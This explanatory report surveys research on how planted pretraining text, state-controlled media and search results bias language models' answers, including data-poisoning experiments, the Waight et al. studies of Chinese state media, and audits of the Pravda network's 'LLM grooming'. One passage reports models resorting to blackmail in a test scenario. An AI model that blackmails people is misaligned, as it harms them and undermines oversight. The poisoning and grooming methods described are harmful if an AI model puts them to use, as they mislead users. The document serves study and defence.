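| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At 0.001 percent, the larger models shifted more before post-training. They also received more planted text, because Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest model got about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest about 520,000. All the results, including those for a 0.01 percent share, fall close to a single curve when sorted by the number of planted tokens. The shift is about 3 points at 26,000 tokens and 10 or 11 points at around 270,000. From about 2.6 million tokens on, it stays between 17 and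 21 points. That is within the range in which false facts took hold in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, although the two methods are very different.

So the count may predict the effect on a preference better than the share of the corpus does, at least before post-training. This could be because most web text doesn't compare Citroën with Renault. A larger corpus contains many more competing pages on a subject like Taiwan, so the share of the text about that subject would probably matter more there than the count or the share of the whole corpus.

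After post-training, only about 1 to 3 points of the effect remained in the two largest models. When the planted text had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which makes it harder for filters to spot, essentially no effect remained in them. Each pair of companies had 20 test pairs, so effects this small are hard to distinguish from zero.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), had a different result. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted conversations that favored certain products or gave wrong answers to factual comparisons. The effect was still measurable after two stages of post-training, and the largest model gave the wrong answer that Texas is smaller than California. The two groups used different post-training data, which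 may explain part of the difference. The 100 million planted tokens are also far more than most outsiders could place.

### What post-training removes and what it may hide

Graf and colleagues measured only the probabilities the models assigned to certain answers. Their test can't show whether post-training erased the brand preference or whether the preference remained but the new chat format no longer triggered it. This matters for input control because a preference that remained might reappear under a different kind of prompt or after further training.

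Experiments on larger models in 2026 suggest that factual claims survive post-training better than dispositions do. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through post-training on documents about an AI system with a hidden concern for animal welfare. The documents also mentioned invented organizations. They then post-trained the model on 200,000 samples. The finished model gave a probability of about 95 percent that the invented organizations and other invented names were real, compared with 53 percent for a model that had not seen the documents. The concern for animal welfare survived less well, scoring 46 out of 100, compared with 29 without the documents and 66 when the documents came after post-training. Commercial post-training is much more extensive, so it might remove more of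 what the documents taught.

Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained partly on documents about how an AI system should behave. Before post-training, this model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19 percent of the time. Post-training raised both rates and narrowed the gap between them. The rates were 31.5 and 37 percent after the first stage, and 32.5 and 45 percent after the second.

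Whether an effect survives seems to depend on what later training rewards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, documents about how AI systems behave made up about 1 percent of the training text. The models then chose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI systems and 51 percent for the one trained with documents about badly behaved ones. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9 percent for the model trained with good examples and was 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples ended up better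 behaved than the one trained on ordinary text.

Post-training therefore left one effect in place and reversed the other. A political slant that agrees with the developer's post-training data would presumably last longer than one that conflicts with it. The post-training data may not contradict most slants, since developers are unlikely to write sample conversations about every border dispute. The experiment also used enormous amounts of text, since 1 percent of the pretraining text was 5 billion tokens. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of training before post-training produced most of the benefit, which supports the view that later text has more influence.

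A small amount of opposing material can counteract earlier training when it addresses the same behavior. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of documents that encouraged one motive over another, and then on examples of decisions. In one version, all the examples were compatible with either motive. In another, 10 percent clearly favored one motive and 10 percent clearly favored the other, which removed most of the documents' effect.

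There is also evidence that training leaves traces that don't show in a model's answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) looked for statistical signs that a model called OLMo 2 had seen particular documents during training. About nine tenths of the raw signal remained after the full post-training recipe. The signal shows that a text left a mark on the model, but it doesn't measure whether the text changed the model's opinions.

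*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in those numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Both versions of the model also continued 84 sentence openings, most of them political. Before post-training, the model often took a side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it argued for abortion rights when given an opening on that topic. After post-training, it described the arguments on each side.

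The finished version still had the partisan direction, but its scores along it covered less than a quarter of the earlier version's range. When Tam pushed the internal numbers toward particular partisan features, the earlier version wrote partisan text, while the finished version stayed balanced. In previous experiments, pushing along the whole partisan direction had reversed the finished version's stance. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects the partisan structure from the output without removing it, and that a long conversation revealing the user's party might reconnect it.

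This evidence comes from one small model released in 2024, and it doesn't quite show a hidden slant. The direction may just reflect knowledge of American politics, since a model needs to distinguish Republican from Democratic arguments to summarize both fairly. The earlier version also leaned left on some openings and right on others, which looks more like imitation of different authors than a single suppressed opinion.

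Even after post-training, models can give mostly non-neutral answers in some tests. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral responses to political questions rose after post-training from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in a Gemma model, from 0 to 11.4 percent in a Llama model and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in a Qwen model.

### Political text in open training data

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines political text already in the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues drew random samples of roughly 175,000 to 475,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They did the same with two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3.

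About 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5 percent of the post-training documents. There were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as many in the post-training data. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones in tests on news articles.

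Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models by scoring both on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Each corpus's score is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O is the number opposing it, so scores run from −1 to 1. They scored the models by their agreement with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings.

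The scores of the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Before any post-training, OLMo 3's scores already had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of its pretraining data. This rose only to 0.96 with the data for the first post-training stage. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

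The study rightly does not claim that the data caused the models' positions. Each correlation is based on only eight points. The pretraining corpora are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model might match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own. The post-training data leans the same way as the pretraining data, so the study can't show whether post-training on data with the opposite slant would remove the slant from pretraining.

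The form of the questions may matter too. Tam argues that agree-or-disagree statements force a model to choose, and that this could partly explain the left-leaning positions many studies report. A model that picks a side on a questionnaire may still give a balanced answer to an open question.

To find out how much political text it takes to change a model's answers, researchers have to vary only that text. Waight and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a model further on Chinese state news.

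## State-controlled media in the training of commercial models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can remove Chinese state news from a commercial model's training data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Waight and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) therefore ran six studies that test indirectly whether state media influences those answers. Most examine commercial models without changing the training data, and one changes the training data of a small open-weight model. None proves that state media changed ChatGPT's answers. The researchers argue only that this explanation fits all six results better than the alternatives.

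Two members of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had studied an earlier form of the problem. *Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The two sets associated words such as "democracy" with different adjectives. Yang and Roberts knew exactly what text each set was trained on, but chatbots are trained on a much larger mixture that their developers keep secret.

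### Official wording in an open corpus

The team first collected text it could trace to the state, so that it could search for state text in training data. It used 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had linked to government scripts. It added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. These two sets make up the study's state-coordinated media.

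The researchers compared these articles with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They looked for shared sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, their measure of similarity is

similarity = s / √(m × n)

where m and n are the numbers of five-word sequences in the two documents and s is the number they share. Two documents with 400 sequences each would have to share 80 to reach the cutoff of 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 percent of them and the other in 95 percent.

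About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched a state-coordinated article. The rate was between 3 and 24 percent for documents that mention political leaders and institutions, and close to the overall rate for soccer and weather.

Waight and colleagues report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. That comparison understates the presence of Wikipedia's text, because it counts official wording wherever it appears but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

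Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include a fiction site and a machinery manufacturer's site. Most matched pages share some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it. The researchers think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than newspapers' own pages do. The 1.64 percent figure therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and it could include pages that quote a script at length to criticize it.

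### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The researchers tested whether commercial models had also learned from state-coordinated text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished this text from other Chinese web text, and about as many phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorized if turning the model's ending into the real one took fewer edits than 40 percent of the longer ending's length.

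The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and completed the general phrases at similar or lower rates. Models can recite only a small part of their training data, so low rates are unsurprising.

Official Chinese is full of set formulas, so a model might guess an ending without having seen the article. To test this, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million web documents. If p is the share of cases in which an opening continues in a particular way, its entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is

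H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the continuations. An opening with only one continuation scores zero. This was true of 44 percent of the general phrases but only 6 percent of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

The researchers also tried longer passages. They took articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half. They found 37 passages that at least one model could finish almost word for word. Claude 3 Opus finished 26 of them and GPT-4o finished nine. Four of the five models could finish a report of Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire at a Moscow airport. Condolence messages are formulaic, so the models may have learned the formula from other messages, but either way they had learned official Chinese wording.

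### Training a model on scripted news

A model can reproduce a text without expressing the same views in its other answers. To test whether state text changes the views a model expresses, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose training data had included very little Chinese. It trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, and on general Chinese web text from which it had removed documents resembling state-coordinated articles. The team matched each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad topic. All the copies then went through the same post-training, mostly in English.

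GPT-4o compared each further-trained copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the post-training. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged the copy's answer more favorable to the Chinese government, so 50 percent means no difference. After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the win rate for questions in Chinese was almost 80 percent. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the total was no more than about 3.3 million tokens, similar to the amount needed for Slocum and colleagues' false facts.

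All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, but scripted news did so the most. The models' answers to one question, asked in Chinese after 64,000 examples, show the difference:

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" system |
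| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

The models' answers to other questions differed less clearly. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model without further training already answered that they were, to an extent. The one trained on general web text gave the same answer and added, wrongly, that China has a multi-party system. The one trained on unscripted news answered that they were fair but listed several problems.

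The effect of scripted news was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It spread most to languages that share written characters with Chinese, with the largest shifts in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. The researchers could therefore test commercial models for influence from Chinese state media by checking whether the models' answers about China were more favorable in Chinese than in English.

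One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that the experiment is weak evidence about commercial models, which train on much more varied text. Waight and colleagues replied that official wording makes up a large share of the open Chinese text about leaders and institutions. They also noted that the model went through post-training after it was trained on the scripted news. But they agreed that nobody can reproduce commercial training without access to the companies.

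The referee's point still limits what the experiment can show. Even on the most heavily scripted subject, about three quarters of the CulturaX documents did not match state text, whereas the extra training for this copy of Llama used only scripted news. That training also came late in pretraining, when text probably has more influence. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect shrank when they translated the post-training data into Chinese. Commercial post-training that includes a lot of Chinese might therefore remove more of the effect.

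### The same questions in Chinese and English

The team tested its prediction in a preregistered study that asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. The team translated every answer into the other language so that raters could compare each pair in one language without knowing which one had been translated. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer that reflected better on the country, leader or institution in question.

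For 70 questions about China, the raters chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance overall, though they clearly preferred the Chinese answer for some of these questions and the English answer for others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more models and countries. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favorable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The gap was not smaller in the more capable models. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom.

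These percentages measure how often one answer was more favorable, but not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favorable would score 100 percent.

People may not typically ask questions such as "Is China an autocracy?" The team therefore repeated the comparison with 822 prompts that users had written in Chinese to a free version of ChatGPT, and with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The four models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

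The ChatGPT users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, and a referee warned that they might not be typical. The slant reaches real users, but the researchers' sample suggests that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in that collection began with Chinese politics.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. This threshold leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Spanish. For each country, they asked roughly 134 questions in English and in the national language, and a model judged which answer was more favorable to the country, its institutions or its leaders.

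The researchers compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable than those in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, such as Norway and Denmark, the national-language answers were about as favorable as the English ones or slightly less so. The researchers suggest that competition among free media encourages negative news. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging political figures.

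The team repeated the analysis with other measures of media control from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political systems. Most measures gave similar results. The results were weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor the internet, which the team expected because some countries have limited media freedom even though their governments lack that capacity.

### Other explanations for the language gap

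Part of the gap for China may exist because people write more warmly about their own country in their own language. General Chinese web text also made Llama more favorable, though scripted news had a larger effect. If affection for one's country were the whole explanation, the gap should also appear in Norwegian and Danish. People in countries with less press freedom may write more favorably about their governments, but media control is one likely reason for that.

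The gap could also arise because English text is unusually hostile to governments that control the press. In the 37-country comparison, the team replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, using 30 percent of the questions. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. The Chinese audits used only English as a comparison, so they show that the two sets of answers differ but not which is closer to the truth.

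Developers could have caused the difference in post-training, more plausibly by accident than on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to both make their models more favorable to governments that control the press more tightly. But if post-training happens mostly in English, it may remove more slant from English answers than from answers in other languages. The slant would still have to be in the model before post-training, and its most likely source is the training text.

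A developer's or regulator's influence can look quite different. The team found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 99 percent of the questions more favorably to China than GPT-4o did, in both English and Chinese.

Translation is a smaller problem, because the judges saw each pair in both languages. If translation made an answer somewhat warmer, the answer would have that advantage in only one of the two comparisons. The results for the GPT models in the 37 countries were nearly the same in both languages. The results for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the judges read the answers in the national language.

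A model used as a judge may share the slant of the model it is judging. In the Chinese audit, human raters found the same pattern as the model judges, and correcting the judges' ratings with a sample of human ratings changed little. In the 37-country comparison, replacing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers also gave similar results. However, only models judged the answers in that comparison, and they may be less reliable judges in Turkmen or Tajik than in English.

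The 37 countries differ in much more than press freedom, including in how much text their languages have online. If a model's poor command of a language made its answers blander or more favorable in general, its answers about other countries should also be more favorable. In the study, answers to questions about the United States and China mostly did not show the same pattern, although answers in languages from countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favorable to China.

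State influence on training text explains the full set of results better than any of these alternatives. The alternatives could still account for part of the gap, but the studies don't show how much.

### What nobody has been able to compare

The biggest limitation, which Waight and colleagues acknowledge, is that no commercial model has a version trained without the effects of state media control. The ideal experiment would be to train two large models on the same text, except that one corpus would leave out what state control had added. Even if someone paid for this, the filtered corpus would still lack everything that censorship had kept off the web.

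Censorship also makes the 37-country comparison harder to interpret. The press freedom index covers suppression as well as propaganda, so a favorable answer in Turkmen could come from added praise, missing criticism or both. The training experiment tested only the effect of adding text.

The two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state scripts or influences, so the match rate in CulturaX probably underestimates the share of such text. But the scripted news in the Llama experiment is more tightly controlled than most state-influenced text, so an equal amount of ordinary state-influenced text would probably have a smaller effect.

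The referee who criticized the training experiment also found the main result unsurprising, because models were known to reflect their training data and earlier studies had found political differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that the result was not obvious, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language, so post-training in one language can change answers in another. They saw their contribution as measuring the influence and connecting it to state media. After the revisions, the referee asked only for a clearer comparison with earlier work.

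The studies measured models' answers, not their effect on readers, so they can't show that any government has benefited. Some coverage went further than this evidence. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) wrote that the results suggest investments in state-run media "are paying dividends in the age of AI."

### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase test, the Chinese–English audit and the country comparison with models current in 2026. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor its government in the national language relative to English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

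The newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones, which shows that developers have not removed all of this wording from their training data. The newer models' corpora may not contain more state media, because larger models memorize more of everything, and these models also completed more of the general phrases.

The researchers also ranked nine current models by how favorable their answers about China were. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength based on its wins and losses. If two models have strengths a and b, the probability that a judge finds the first one more favorable is

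P = a / (a + b)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy."

The replication did not include the training experiment, so the most direct evidence that state text causes the language gap still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which are small and old by current standards.

### When an institution's text has the most influence

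Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution should have the most influence on a model when it publishes a critical mass of text on a subject, words its main ideas very consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country.

The six studies only partly test the hypothesis that state media influence a model more when their wording is consistent and the state has a language mostly to itself. Scripted news changed Llama's answers more than unscripted news did, which would make sense if consistent wording matters. But scripted articles may also praise the government more, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The comparison of 37 countries can't show whether having a language mostly to itself increases a state's influence, because all of them passed the same language threshold. The team's smaller study of vaccine schedules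 suggests that it does.

China only partly meets the conditions. About 71 percent of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but Chinese is not scarce online compared with most languages. Turkmenistan meets the language condition much better, but answers in Turkmen reach far fewer people.

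## Search results that a chatbot reads before it answers

A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through web search on the day it goes online, without any change to the model, whereas it usually takes many months to affect them through training.

### From a question to a set of links

When a question calls for a search, the model writes its own search queries instead of passing on the user's words. It might turn "Is this vaccine safe?" into one query about trial results and another about side effects. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of AI search engines in two markets, found that the engines write new queries for every answer, so the same question can bring up different pages on different days.

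The engines then rank pages by how well they match these queries in meaning. A common way to do this is to convert the query and each page into embeddings, here lists of numbers for whole texts rather than single words, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the query and the page, treated as vectors, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Texts about the same thing score close to 1. The score doesn't depend on whether a page is accurate or who published it, so a developer who wants the ranking to reflect either has to add another factor.

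Software then copies text from the best-ranked pages into the model's input, along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer with links. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) recorded the search queries ChatGPT ran, the pages they returned and which of those pages ChatGPT cited.

A link under an answer is imperfect evidence of where the answer came from. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore measures separately how often engines select a page and how much the page seems to influence the answer. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the linked pages for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

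### How search differs from training as a route of influence

A model may need thousands of documents to learn a false claim in training, where the claim competes with the rest of the corpus. When a chatbot runs a search, the claim competes only with the other pages that rank well for that query, and one page may be enough to mislead the chatbot if no other page addresses the question.

Search can also bring a new false story into a chatbot's answers within weeks. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes a chatbot that repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. The chatbot cited an article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report on 6 March.

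A page's effect on a chatbot's answers ends when the page drops out of the search results, so it is easier to reverse than a claim learned in training, which stays until the developer trains the model again. Search companies can also intervene in individual cases. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed NPR's test, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries.

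Developers can block a website by its domain name so that the chatbot never reads it, but they don't always do so, even when the outlet is under sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots citing such an outlet. A domain block also doesn't stop a chatbot from reading copies of the same text on other sites.

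### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials on about 150 websites. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the French government agency Viginum identified it in February 2024. Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites. By early 2025 they targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages, under names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com.

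Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state outlet RT. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. It inferred that the network was probably meant to influence AI models by publishing large amounts of text for them to learn or retrieve, a tactic it called LLM grooming.

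Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimization to push their pages higher in search results. Some of their content also reaches chatbots through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited the network's pages.

NewsGuard explained grooming mainly as a way to fill training data with propaganda, but most of its evidence concerns search. Seven of the ten chatbots it tested linked to Pravda articles, some only weeks old. NewsGuard wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems," but its audit found links to only 92 articles.

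### Five audits

NewsGuard's audit found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned that figure after testing four chatbots about seven weeks later. NPR, the American public radio network, ran a test with NewsGuard in July 2026. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, a group that tracks disinformation. The largest study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, and its two researchers summarize it in Greene and Shapiro (2026), *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

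| Audit | Questions | Models | Answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 45 prompts on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 450 | Repeats the claim, either as fact or with only a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on claims spread by the network | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 416 | Confirms the claim; links to the network | 5%; 8% |
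| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions on 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran | 6 chatbots | 180 | Challenges the claim from the start and reaches the right conclusion | About 75% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 256 | Repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine | 5 models | Nearly 90,000 | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

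The choice of questions probably explains most of the differences. GDI asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard posed as a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Greene and Shapiro also included ordinary questions about Ukraine, and the models' answers to those agreed with Kremlin narratives even less often than their answers overall.

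The sources a chatbot links to depend on a question's subject as well as its wording. In an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), questions about peace talks brought up twice as many links to Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. Google objected to NPR's test for a related reason, calling its queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

The audits also count different things as repeating a claim. GDI's 70 percent includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers in which it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. Those answers make up about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of all Mistral's, which are fairer figures to compare with the 5 percent that Alyukov and colleagues found.

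The chatbots' failure rate in NPR's test was either 7 or about 25 percent, depending on whether partly right answers count as failures. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the chatbots debunked the narrative in about 75 percent of 180 answers and completely failed to challenge it in 12, or 7 percent. The remaining answers, roughly 18 percent, were partly right. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

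NewsGuard counted a chatbot's answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation, and for not publishing all the prompts it used. But NewsGuard's scoring rules put clear rebuttals in a separate category, so the first criticism applies mainly to hedged answers. It is difficult to settle without the full set of prompts and answers.

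Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. A small sample makes an estimate less certain, but it doesn't push the estimate upward. If NewsGuard's 450 answers were independent of one another, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.336 × 0.664 / 450) ≈ 0.044

or about 4 percentage points. But the answers concern only 15 claims, and answers about the same claim tend to go the same way. In the extreme case, where all 30 answers about a claim agree, 15 replaces 450 in the formula and the margin grows to 24 points. Chance could then account for much of the gap, although the audit by Alyukov and colleagues was also small and produced a lower figure than Greene and Shapiro's. This again suggests that the questions and scoring matter more than scale.

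The five audits can't show whether chatbots have improved over time, because none repeated an earlier audit in full. The 2026 audits tested newer models on different claims. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, but only after its report had received wide attention, so developers may already have fixed some of the failures. Even the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from a denial to a statement that it had.

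Counting the links in chatbots' answers gives yet another result. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, found that major AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers to questions about international conflicts. FDD objects to state media from Qatar and Turkey as well as from Russia and China, and an answer can cite an outlet while disputing what it published. NPR found that chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to see which sources it had used.

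In the audits, chatbots seldom endorsed Kremlin claims when answering ordinary questions about the war, but they often passed on such claims when propaganda sites were nearly the only ones covering the subject. None of the audits measured how often real users ask about such subjects. NPR and Alyukov and colleagues also asked their questions only in English, whereas the slant from training tends to be stronger in the language of the state that controls the media.

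NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. On 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15 percent, every relevant link repeated the false narrative, about twice the chatbots' rate of complete failure. The gap might be smaller without Russia's Yandex, one of the four search engines. AI summaries above the search results failed more often than either, though Google's debunked most of the narratives. Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

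### Data voids

A data void is a subject with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of the links to Pravda that they found. A model that finds only poor sources on a question may use them, even if nobody planned to influence it.

They wrote three of their prompts about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The other five came from NewsGuard and were also very specific. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the rates were:

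| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used the links to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim as unverified or disputed, but only one warned that the Pravda site was a source of disinformation. Almost all the links came from Copilot, so the pattern reflects its search system more than chatbots in general.

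Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues, who tested models on false narratives with little reliable coverage, supports the same conclusion. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93 percent of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 percent of the others. The fact-checks may not explain the whole difference, since fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove.

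Some voids, like the one around Volnoye, are difficult to fill because newspapers have little reason to report that a village has not changed hands. A Russian report that troops "liberated" Volnoye matches the question almost perfectly in meaning. An independent list of captured villages that leaves out Volnoye is better evidence, but it matches the question less well, so ranking by similarity favors the false report.

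GDI responds to the data void explanation by arguing that adversaries can create voids as well as exploit them. Someone who invents an event creates a subject that no reliable source has covered. Until journalists notice the story, its inventor controls nearly everything a search can find about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids artificially, but see the main problem as the uneven quality of information online.

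This weakens their test of the two explanations. They reasoned that if grooming worked, links to Pravda would appear in answers to many kinds of questions, and that links confined to obscure subjects would point to data voids. That prediction is reasonable for grooming through training, which might change a model's answers across a whole subject. But someone trying to influence search results would do best on obscure subjects, where there is less competition. The pattern they found therefore fits both an accidental void and a deliberate one.

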